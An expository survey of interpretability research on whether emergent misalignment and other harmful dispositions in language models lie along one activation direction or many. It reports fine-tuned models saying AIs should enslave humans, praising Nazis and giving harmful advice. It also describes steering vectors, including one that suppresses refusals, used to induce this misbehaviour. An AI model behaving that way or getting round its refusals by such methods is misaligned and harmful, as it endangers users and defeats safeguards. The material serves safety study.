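# Whether language models represent harmful dispositions as one direction or many

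## What it means for a disposition to be one direction or many

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Such models have dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way across many prompts, such as refusing dangerous requests, flattering the user, deceiving, or giving harmful advice. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the network's internal numbers that correspond to a disposition. They often report a single direction, meaning roughly that the model shows more of the behaviour as one combination of those numbers grows. In other experiments, on what looks like the same disposition, they find several directions or a great many. Anyone who wants to remove a harmful disposition, or monitor a model for it, needs to know how many directions are involved.

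Much of the recent work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and didn't mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. It also asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal advice in reply to harmless questions that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of such questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

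In control experiments, similar training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, say for teaching purposes. So the code alone cannot be responsible, and Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent it suggests matters. A natural guess is that fine-tuning turns up one thing inside the model, a general badness that the insecure code and the Nazi sympathies have in common. Whether that guess is right depends a good deal on what counts as "one thing".

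### Directions, and what one can do with them

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its own output to it. The vector after a given layer, written h, is therefore the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of every layer up to that point.

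One can picture h as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector r of length one, and the dot product r·h measures how far h extends along r. Cosine similarity compares two directions. It is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, two directions picked at random typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 is very unlikely to arise by chance, even though the directions are 60 degrees apart. Several directions span a subspace, which is the set of all their weighted sums, and its rank is the number of independent directions in it.

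The usual reason to expect directions is the linear representation hypothesis. As formulated in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), it holds that h is approximately a sum of fixed vectors, one for each property of the text (such as being in French or mentioning a dog), each scaled by how much of that property is present. If the hypothesis is true and a disposition is this sort of property, then the disposition has a direction, but either condition might fail.

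One way to find a candidate direction is to average the activations on examples that show the disposition and subtract the average on examples that do not, which gives the difference in means. Another is to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the entries of h to predict whether the disposition is present. The probe's weights also form a direction, usually a different one, because they can depend on how activations vary within each group and not only on the group averages.

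With a candidate in hand there are two common interventions. Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model runs, h' = h + αr, where α sets the strength. Directional ablation takes it out:

h' = h − (r·h)r

The bracket measures how much of r the activation contains, and the formula subtracts exactly that much, so r·h' is zero for any h. If h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), for example, then h' = (0, 4). To ablate a subspace, one repeats this for each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it. Some papers instead suppress a behaviour by steering with a negative α, which subtracts the same amount of r from every activation and so may remove too much or too little to make r·h' zero.

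A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for many directions at once and needs no labelled examples. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation as

h ≈ b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector and nearly all the coefficients f are zero for any one token. Training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the total size of the coefficients, and the second penalty keeps the sum short. In Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the largest dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token; the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to a third escaped it. Many papers call the dictionary entries features. It is safer to call them latents and to keep "feature" for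 a property that the model itself represents, since a bigger dictionary tends to replace one latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting) while the model stays the same. Labels on latents also need care. Templeton and colleagues found latents for lying and deception, and warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

### Five claims

With these tools in view, "this disposition is one direction" can mean at least five things.

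| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Reading: one direction tells whether the disposition is at work | Projection onto the direction separates fresh examples correctly |
| Production: adding one direction brings the disposition about | Steering makes a model misbehave that otherwise would not |
| Removal: taking one direction out abolishes the disposition | No cases survive directional ablation |
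| Transfer: the same direction works in other models or on other data sets | A direction from one source reads or steers in another |
| Co-occurrence: harmful behaviours appear together | Models that do more of one harmful thing do more of the others |

Co-occurrence concerns only behaviour, so one can test it without looking inside the network. Testing the other claims requires access to activations. Shi and colleagues draw similar distinctions on a six-level scale, which runs from a feature's statistical presence in the activations, through recovering its direction and successfully intervening on it, to a faithful account of the mechanism. They add that the levels do not form a chain of logical implications, and the same is true of the five claims in the table.

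A single vector can detect a disposition that a model represents along two directions. Suppose a model deceives in two unrelated ways. On half of the deceptive prompts, the activation shifts relative to honest prompts by a unit vector a, and on the other half it shifts by a perpendicular unit vector b. The difference in means is always a single vector, in this case (a + b)/2. Scaled to length one, it has a cosine of 0.71 with both a and b. It detects deception well, because both kinds of deceptive prompt score 0.71 along it and honest prompts score zero. Steering along it adds some of both shifts, so it may well produce deception too.

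On a prompt whose shift is a, ablating the direction leaves (a − b)/2, which still has half the squared length of the original shift. Whether the model still deceives depends on what its later layers do with the remainder. With ten perpendicular mechanisms in equal proportion, ablation would remove only a tenth of the squared length of each shift. The recipe returns one direction however many mechanisms there are, so the researcher would have had no warning of this.

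### Reading without control

In real models, too, a direction that detects a property can fail to control the related behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small model Gemma 2-2B-it about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and about real counterparts. From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two perfectly, with an AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item) of 1.000. The model still invented answers about most of the fakes. When the researchers added the difference between the mean activations for fake and real items to the model's activations, it refused less often and made up more. A direction that makes the opening words of a refusal more likely could change the behaviour. Its cosine with their hand-built detecting direction was 0.12, an angle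 of about 83 degrees.

More than one direction could detect the difference between fake and real. The hand-built detector and the difference in means both separated the two almost perfectly, but had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other. For output format, by contrast, a single vector in the same model both predicted whether the model was about to wrap its answer in code-block markers and, when added, stopped it from doing so every time. So the same direction can both detect a behavior and control it, but one has to check whether it does.

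Probing and steering work best with different directions partly because a probe improves when it discounts directions along which activations vary for irrelevant reasons, while a steering vector does not benefit from this. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models with directions ranging from the plain difference in means to one that fully corrects for such variation. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that none could do better just by being applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for steering were closer to the difference in means than the best directions for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

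The difference in means is not always the best direction to steer with, as its effect on the questions about Norlandia shows. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how a model handles conflicting instructions, the average of four probes, one for each type of conflict, worked best, raising the paper's behavioural score from 0.132 to 0.530. The direction that best separated the cases raised it only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. These experiments all show that a good reading score is not a reliable basis for choosing a steering direction. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a signal may even be readable in the activations yet have no causal effect on what the model writes.

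### Production without removal

Even if adding a direction to a model produces a disposition, subtracting it may not remove that disposition. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes an SAE latent in GPT-4o that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, although some were incoherent at the strengths required. Subtracting the direction almost completely suppressed misbehaviour in a model fine-tuned on insecure code, but did not do so in a model fine-tuned on bad legal information. This suggests that the legal model's misbehaviour depends partly on something else, but subtracting a fixed amount does not ablate the direction, and the amount may have been too small.

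*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a cleaner test. It studies a mode of response it calls derailing, which a single direction is enough to produce. The experiment projected that direction out at all 80 layers of the model, since a later layer can restore what an earlier edit removed. Derailments fell from 21 in 50 to 9 in 50 in one split of the data and from 23 in 50 to 5 in 50 in the other. This is a large effect, but roughly a fifth to two fifths of the derailments remained.

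Ablating a direction could also remove a behavior even if adding that direction doesn't produce it. A model has to understand a question before it can answer deceptively, so an ablation that damages its understanding would end the deception and impair much else. Adding the same direction to an honest model would not make it lie. A drop in deception to zero therefore means little unless the model's other abilities survive.

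Even if a direction both produces and suppresses a behaviour, other directions may do the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue for this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small changes, the later layers act on a steering vector v roughly as multiplication by a matrix J. If a nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output, and so do infinitely many other vectors. The argument is sound but limited, because J differs from prompt to prompt, and a v₀ that has no effect on one prompt may have one on the next.

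Their experiments suggest that this freedom exists in practice. For five traits, such as formality and politeness, they built one steering vector from the difference in means and another from the main axis of variation in the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on the output never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. Two vectors that both had very little effect might also pass this test. Still, the claim that a trait has a single direction now needs more evidence than steering alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says that steering identifies a "control handle", and treats the claim that the model itself uses that vector to represent the concept as a further one.

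### Transfer and co-occurrence

Two different models do not share coordinates, so a direction from one has no meaning in the other without a map between their activations. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps on neutral text and used them to transfer directions between models. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, although only three pairs gave a clear result by the criteria set in advance. Directions may thus transfer fairly well for detecting a concept but less well for steering. Models fine-tuned from the same base need no map, and researchers have found a misalignment direction that carries over from one such model to others.

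A method can separate test items well and still find different directions in different data sets. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the differences in means from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.82, so each half gave much the same direction. A regularised method separated test items about equally well, but its two directions had a cosine of only 0.29.

Harmful behaviours co-occur in at least two groups that training can change separately. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, brings in many others. Yet the insecure-code models tested by Betley and colleagues typically still refused explicit harmful requests. Betley and colleagues also tested models that had been through jailbreak fine-tuning, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but did not show the broad misalignment.

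Even a tight correlation would not have settled whether the behaviours share one direction. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once and could strengthen twenty unrelated directions in the same run, so the behaviours would rise together with no common cause inside the network. Conversely, a single direction might control several behaviours that show no correlation in a survey of models, if those models hardly differ along it.

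### How many directions is "low rank"?

Researchers often have a set of vectors from different data sets or training runs and want to know how many directions they amount to. The standard tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the vectors' total squared length, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the largest share of what is left, and so on. If the first few directions account for nearly all of it, the set is called "low rank", though this is far from a definite measurement.

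Take n unit vectors, every pair of which has the same positive cosine c. Their total squared length is n. The table of all their dot products has 1 on the diagonal and c everywhere else, and the eigenvalues of that table are the squared singular values. One eigenvalue belongs to the equal mixture of all the vectors, and is 1 + (n − 1)c. The other n − 1 are all equal to 1 − c. The first direction's share is therefore

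(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

If 55 unit vectors all have a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.95, the largest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix is 52.3, so a single direction accounts for 52.3/55, or 95%, of their total squared length. With 11 vectors and a cosine similarity of 0.5, the share is 6/11, or 55%.

| | 55 vectors, c = 0.95 | 11 vectors, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first direction | 95% | 55% |
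| Directions needed for 90% | 1 | 9 |
| Directions needed for 99% | 44 | 11 |
| Exact rank | 55 | 11 |
| Share of the first direction after centring | 1.9% | 10% |

The 55 vectors lie within about 18 degrees of one another, yet their rank is 1, 44 or 55, depending on the threshold. The last row shows the effect of centring, a routine step in statistics that subtracts the average of all the vectors from each one before the decomposition. This removes the component that the vectors share, and what remains spreads evenly over 54 directions.

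The first component's share also depends on the number of vectors, and is 33% even for three perpendicular vectors. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, decomposed three directions for declining to answer, one from each of three data sets, without centring them. The pairwise cosines were between 0.24 and 0.57, and the first component's share was 55–67%, about what the formula gives for cosines of that size. They call the component dominant, but caution that SVD returns a leading component even from weakly related inputs, so the geometry alone does not establish a shared mechanism.

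Published claims about misalignment depend on choices of this kind. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) calls the misalignment subspace low-dimensional and uses ten dimensions because the curve of explained variance bends at roughly that point, though the same curve could also support five or twenty. It decomposes activations on misaligned responses, which also contain features common to the model's normal responses. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) instead takes the difference in activation for each prompt, subtracts the average difference and keeps the leading directions. That average is the difference in means, which other studies would call the misalignment direction, so the components describe how prompts vary around it. The ranks from the two procedures are therefore not comparable.

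The squared length of a component doesn't reliably show how much it influences the model's output. In an experiment by Galeone and colleagues, fake and real entities were 6.9 times as far apart along the direction used to detect fake ones as along an average random direction. But when the researchers removed the component along that direction from the final activation for the Norlandia question, the model's next-token prediction hardly changed.

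## The shared direction in emergently misaligned models

The best evidence that emergent misalignment uses one direction comes from comparing several misaligned versions of the same model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model with 48 layers, on bad advice instead of insecure code. They used three datasets, covering medicine, personal finance and extreme sports, each of which makes the model misbehave on unrelated questions. They then asked whether the resulting models had changed internally in the same way.

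### Extracting, adding and removing the direction

The group fine-tuned with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them. The simplest adapter has rank 1 and consists of two vectors, A and B. For an input x, it adds (A·x)B to the layer's output, so B sets the direction of the change and A·x sets its size. The group's largest fine-tunes used 336 rank-32 adapters across every layer. Smaller fine-tunes used nine rank-1 adapters, or just one.

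To find a direction, the researchers had GPT-4o score a fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers counted as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. By this measure, 18.8% of the largest medical fine-tune's answers to a standard set of open-ended questions were misaligned. The researchers then calculated a difference-in-means vector between misaligned and aligned answers for each of the 48 layers, averaging over all answer tokens.

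Adding one of these vectors to the original chat model, at the layer the vector came from, made that model misaligned too. The effect appeared from layer 12 to layer 31 and was strongest in the middle of the network, where up to 50% of answers were misaligned.

To test removal, the group ablated the layer-24 direction in a model that gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the group's ablation at layer 24 alone reduced the rate to 4%, and that ablation at every layer, which prevents later layers from restoring the direction, reduced it to 0.25%.

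Ablating the direction also reduced misalignment in models other than the one it came from. Ablating a vector from the nine-adapter medical fine-tune reduced misaligned answers in the 336-adapter extreme-sports fine-tune from 20.2% to 4.5%. Another transfer reduced them by 90%. Directions extracted separately from the different fine-tunes had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another in all but four layers.

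In these models, a single direction comfortably passes the tests of production, removal and transfer. But Nadaf points out that every model is a low-rank fine-tune of the same released checkpoint. The transfer tests therefore cover different data sets and adapter layouts, but not models that began from different weights.

### What one direction leaves out

Soligo and colleagues caution against concluding that misalignment is one-dimensional. They write that the direction's effectiveness does not rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions, and some of their results suggest there is one.

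The researchers noticed that misaligned answers came in recognisable kinds, such as sexism or encouragement to make money illegally, so they sorted the answers by topic and calculated a difference-in-means vector for each of gender, medicine and finance. When they steered the model with the gender vector, all of its misaligned answers were sexist. The topic vectors had cosines of between 0.65 and 0.95 with the general misalignment direction. A vector with a cosine of 0.95 has only about 10% of its squared length outside the general direction, but one with a cosine of 0.65 has 58% outside it. The researchers suggest that a "sexism" vector may simply be the general direction plus the ordinary direction for gender as a topic, in which case the model has no separate mechanism for sexism.

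A single rank-1 adapter at layer 24 is enough to cause emergent misalignment. The adapter adds only its B vector, so B works as a learned steering vector. B is nearly orthogonal to the difference in means at that layer, with a cosine of 0.04, although both cause misalignment and one would expect them to be similar. Nadaf calculates that this cosine is about 2.9 standard deviations above what random vectors would give in 5,120 dimensions, so the two may overlap slightly.

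Soligo and colleagues offer two explanations and have some evidence for each. The first is that both vectors may contain the direction that matters, along with much that is irrelevant. When they projected the difference in means out of B, misalignment fell from 17% to 13%, even though a cosine of 0.04 means the projection removed less than 0.2% of B's squared length. The second is that later layers may turn different inputs into similar results. The changes the two vectors cause downstream do grow more alike, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe a similar situation for steering vectors in general, where quite different vectors have the same effect.

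The nine-adapter model learned both general misalignment and a narrower misalignment specific to medical answers. Because each adapter reduces its input to one number, A·x, the group could train classifiers on nine numbers per token. Two of the adapters were active mainly for misaligned medical answers, while six others distinguished misaligned from aligned answers outside medicine. Steering with only some of the adapters supported this division.

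Jacob Dunefsky's post *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* gives more direct evidence on how many vectors can cause emergent misalignment. For each of four pieces of harmful code, such as a command that deletes every file on a server, Dunefsky used gradient descent to find a vector that makes Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct write that code in reply to a single prompt. Each of the four vectors produced broad misalignment when added to the model on unrelated questions together with a second vector that suppresses refusals. With one of the four, the model named Hitler in 17 of 100 answers about whom to invite to dinner. The refusal-suppressing vector alone caused far less of this.

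The four vectors had pairwise cosines of 0.217 to 0.374, with a median of 0.272. Random vectors in a space of this size would have cosines of around 0.014, so the four have something in common. If they share a single direction, the median cosine implies that it makes up about 27% of each vector's squared length, and the rest is specific to the example. A fifth vector, which Dunefsky optimised to make the model reply "Killing all humans" to a harmless question, had cosines of only about 0.1 with the other four.

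The effect of a code vector also depended on the steering strength. At low strengths, it produced general misalignment, such as talk of suppressing dissent. At high strengths, the model began to write about hacking or just output code. Dunefsky tentatively suggests that weak steering lets the model keep to the question, so only the general part of the vector affects the answer, while strong steering overrides the question. The same vector may therefore look like a general misalignment direction at one strength and a narrow one at another.

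### Why training finds the general solution

In a follow-up post, *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, Soligo and Turner tried to train a model to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned more broadly. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice made the model give bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but also made it misaligned on about 40% of general ones. They also tried mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the model was still broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. Diluting the data further removed the broad misalignment, but also almost all of the bad medical advice.

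An explicit penalty worked. During training, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on questions outside medicine and added it to the loss. KL divergence measures how far apart two models' predicted probabilities are. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions, so a narrow solution exists. The researchers then compared it with the general solution, using a single steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter.

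In all three set-ups the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data, and usually did so with smaller weights. It was also more robust. The test replaced the learned weights x by

x′ = √(1 − ε²)x + εy

where y is random noise perpendicular to x, and for every ε the narrow solution's loss rose more. Finally, when they took a narrow model and went on training it without the penalty, it drifted back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

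Oddly, the model that misbehaves everywhere does better on the medical examples than the one trained for exactly those. In the discussion below the post, one of the authors suggested that a narrow model has to decide each time whether a question is medical, and that rare mistakes add a lot to the loss. As an invented example, suppose the general model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 on every medical question. Its average loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Suppose the narrow model gives it 0.7 on 95% of questions but 0.001 on the 5% that it fails to recognise as medical. Its average probability is higher, but so is its average loss, at 0.68, because the negative logarithm is very large for probabilities near zero. A commenter objected that language models have no trouble recognising a medical question and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The authors presented their explanation as a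 guess.

Behavioural tests can miss misalignment that a model has learned. When Soligo and Turner used a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions and appeared to be only narrowly misaligned. Scaling up the weights that training had added made these models broadly misaligned. They had learned the general direction, but too weakly for it to show in their answers.

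The group's 2026 conference paper on the same question reaches the same conclusion and, according to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), also reports that the general solution has more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternatives by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. No run was meaningfully better aligned than the others while fitting the training data equally well.

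If a general misalignment direction is an efficient solution and the optimiser tends to find efficient solutions, separate fine-tunes should converge on it. But Soligo and Turner compared two solutions for one kind of data, so their comparisons don't show whether a model trained on something quite different, such as code, would learn the same general solution.

### Shared components

The convergence appears to extend to the parts of the network that produce these directions. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has 16 in each of its 36 layers. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned this model separately on the medical, financial and sports data. For each fine-tune, they copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this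 turned the activation at layer 23 towards that fine-tune's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five by this measure for all three fine-tunes.

With 368 candidate heads, the expected number of such coincidences by chance is about 0.001. The overlap is a little less surprising than that, because Haseeb and Tahir calculated all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written. Three versions of one model would give similar directions on identical texts even if the fine-tunes had little in common.

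The behavioural test does not depend on this. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced, and compared the result with that of doing the same to ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers, unmodified | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
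| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect is large for finance and sports. For medicine, the advantage over random heads is about 11 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 20). Each rate comes from 144 answers to only nine different prompts, so the intervals have to be wide. Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tune to another. The transplants reproduced between 59% and 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own heads. They measured this by the probability that model assigned to fixed misaligned answers, and did not test what it wrote. They used one base model and one training run for each data set.

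There are also signs of sharing in the weights. Nadaf cites a 2025 paper by Arturi and colleagues which reports that narrow fine-tunes on different tasks change overlapping low-rank subspaces of the parameters. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning a small set of weights before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment for all three kinds of bad advice. But the pruning and head experiments use the same three data sets as Soligo and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence that the convergence extends beyond those data sets.

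### Directions that do not carry over

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested data beyond those three sets. They fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on bad advice, insecure code, and an aesthetic set in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical and aesthetic sets as programming exercises with the same content, so the answer about recorders, for example, became the return value of a Python function. They then extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model by Soligo and colleagues' method and compared the directions layer by layer.

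| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical, financial | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | medical, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | financial, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | medical, aesthetic | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | medical, medical as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | medical, aesthetic as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

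The medical and financial directions are about as similar as Soligo and colleagues found, which replicates their result in a different family of models. The insecure-code direction is nearly orthogonal to the medical one. Given these average cosines, the leading singular direction of the three Olmo vectors accounts for 59% of their total squared length and the next for 34%, so the three data sets gave roughly two directions.

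Li and colleagues then tested whether the insecure-code direction could control the medical model. Without intervention, the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction, taken from layer 32, lowered this to 1.30%. Ablating the insecure-code direction from the same layer raised it to 15.28%, more than triple the rate without intervention.

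The geometry does not explain this surprising rise in misalignment. If the two directions have a cosine near zero, removing one leaves the other almost unchanged, so misalignment should have stayed about the same. The rise must come from something else that the insecure-code direction affects in the medical model, perhaps whatever was keeping most of that model's answers harmless. The comparison has no random direction as a control, so we cannot tell how much of the rise any ablation at that layer would have caused. It also does not include an ablation of the insecure-code direction in the insecure-code model, so the extraction may have failed to find what controls misalignment there. In that case, the direction's failure to transfer would mean little.

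This result also comes from one ablation pair in one base model, with a starting rate of 4.48%, compared with 17% or 20% for Soligo and colleagues. At a rate that low, a change in the answers to one question can shift the total considerably. Li and colleagues themselves found that when they added a random token or two to the end of each of the same eight questions, the average harmfulness of the answers varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100 between variants, depending on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that misalignment rates are sensitive to the choice of questions, judge and thresholds. The low cosines are firmer evidence against a universal direction, since they hold at every layer and in two models.

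Other experiments have found similarities between insecure code and other misbehaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports a direction in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that responds both to insecure code and to harmful answers in general. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model separately on six data sets, including insecure code, and trained linear classifiers to predict from activations how harmful an answer was. Classifiers trained on one fine-tuned model worked well on the others. Their analysis is preliminary, and if the models all answered the same questions, a classifier could do well partly by recognising which questions tend to draw harmful answers. Even if the results hold, they need not conflict with Li's, because a direction that predicts harmfulness in many models may not control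 it in any of them, as the tests of made-up entities showed for a different property.

### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose instead that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation and is strongest for prompts that resemble the training data. They used 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each prompt could plausibly receive a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning the model, they recorded its activation on each prompt and measured the distance (one minus the cosine) from the average activation on the fine-tuning prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how harmful its answers were.

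Answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the mean Spearman rank correlation was −0.73. For the models before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so fine-tuning creates the pattern.

The correlation is easy to overestimate, however, because Li and colleagues calculated it from averages. They sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20 and correlated the bin averages. Averaging 20 prompts removes most of the scatter between them. If that scatter is independent from one prompt to the next, the mean ordinary correlation of −0.72 across bins corresponds to only about −0.22 across individual prompts, or about 5% of the variance. They also plotted the layer with the strongest correlation, though the pattern held across many layers. Distance therefore predicts well which regions of prompts will be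 worst affected, but it probably predicts poorly how the model will answer a particular prompt.

The measurements have two further weaknesses. In the three sets of bad advice, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which by itself leaves more room for a harmful answer. Insecure code did not have this problem and still showed the effect. The judge's scores also agreed only moderately with human ratings of 200 answers, with a correlation of 0.60, and about as well with the scores of two other AI models. Random errors by the judge would tend to weaken a correlation with distance from the training data, but a judge that was harsher on certain subjects could create one.

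Independent work supports the general idea. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers to the same prompts would be afterward. Their predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variance on held-out questions. They also found that fine-tuning shifts activations on training and test prompts in similar directions. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that some common remedies remove misalignment on generic tests but leave it intact on prompts that resemble the training data.

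The distance effect is compatible with a general misalignment direction, although Li and colleagues present it as a challenge to that idea. A rank-1 adapter always adds the same vector B, multiplied by A·x, so it may add a large multiple of B for inputs that resemble the training data and a small one for others. Harmfulness would then fall with distance even if the model had exactly one misalignment direction. The distance effect is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches on misalignment for all prompts at once. When Li and colleagues instead instructed models to be evil, answers were more harmful on average, and their harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance, with correlations from −0.66 to 0.69 in four models.

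Neither distance nor projection onto the usual misalignment direction predicted the effect of the extra tokens and of paraphrases well. Correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.07 for distance and from −0.06 to 0.69 for the projection. Li and colleagues also fitted a direction specifically to predict harmfulness scores. Its correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.75, but it has to be refitted for each fine-tuned model.

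### Does the format of the data explain the convergence?

Besides bad advice, the three original data sets share a format, in which a user asks for a recommendation and the assistant replies in prose. GPT-4o generated all three with the same system prompt, which instructed it to make the misalignment subtle, narrow and plausible. A commenter on Soligo and Turner's post suggested that a model might learn a two-sentence prompt like this more easily than a rule about medicine. The directions might therefore be similar because of the data sets' shared format or origin.

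The format of the data affects how misaligned a model becomes. When Li and colleagues compared data sets with the same content in code and conversational formats, the code version always caused less misalignment, by 52.5% on average. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found more misalignment from incorrect advice than from insecure code, and attributes the difference to how the advice data was generated. Other superficial properties matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that when a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, the effect depended largely on the length of the answers.

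The format of the data also affects the direction. In Qwen, the medical direction has a cosine of 0.80 with the aesthetic direction, which comes from data with a similar format but different content. Its cosine is 0.46 with the direction from the same medical content written as code, and −0.12 with a direction from data that differ in both format and content. Format therefore appears to matter more than content, but content also contributes, since 0.46 is far above chance. The aesthetic and medical data come from different authors, so a common origin can't fully explain why their directions are similar.

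Neither a conversational format nor the extraction method used by Soligo and colleagues guarantees that directions from different datasets will converge. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless questions and answers about privacy, gender equality and physical safety that teach habits harmful in other contexts. For example, models trained on answers encouraging researchers to share their data went on to recommend sharing app users' private data. The directions for the three domains, extracted with the same method, were nearly perpendicular. This is not emergent misalignment in the usual sense, because the training data were harmless and the bad behaviour stayed mostly within its own domain.

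Of Weckauff and colleagues' six fine-tuned models, those trained on medical, financial and sports advice described themselves as misaligned, while those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice described themselves as aligned, despite giving harmful answers. Format does not neatly explain this split either, because the legal advice data has the same format as the first group's data, yet the model trained on it described itself as aligned. The split does match the origin of the data, since the first three datasets all come from Soligo and Turner's group.

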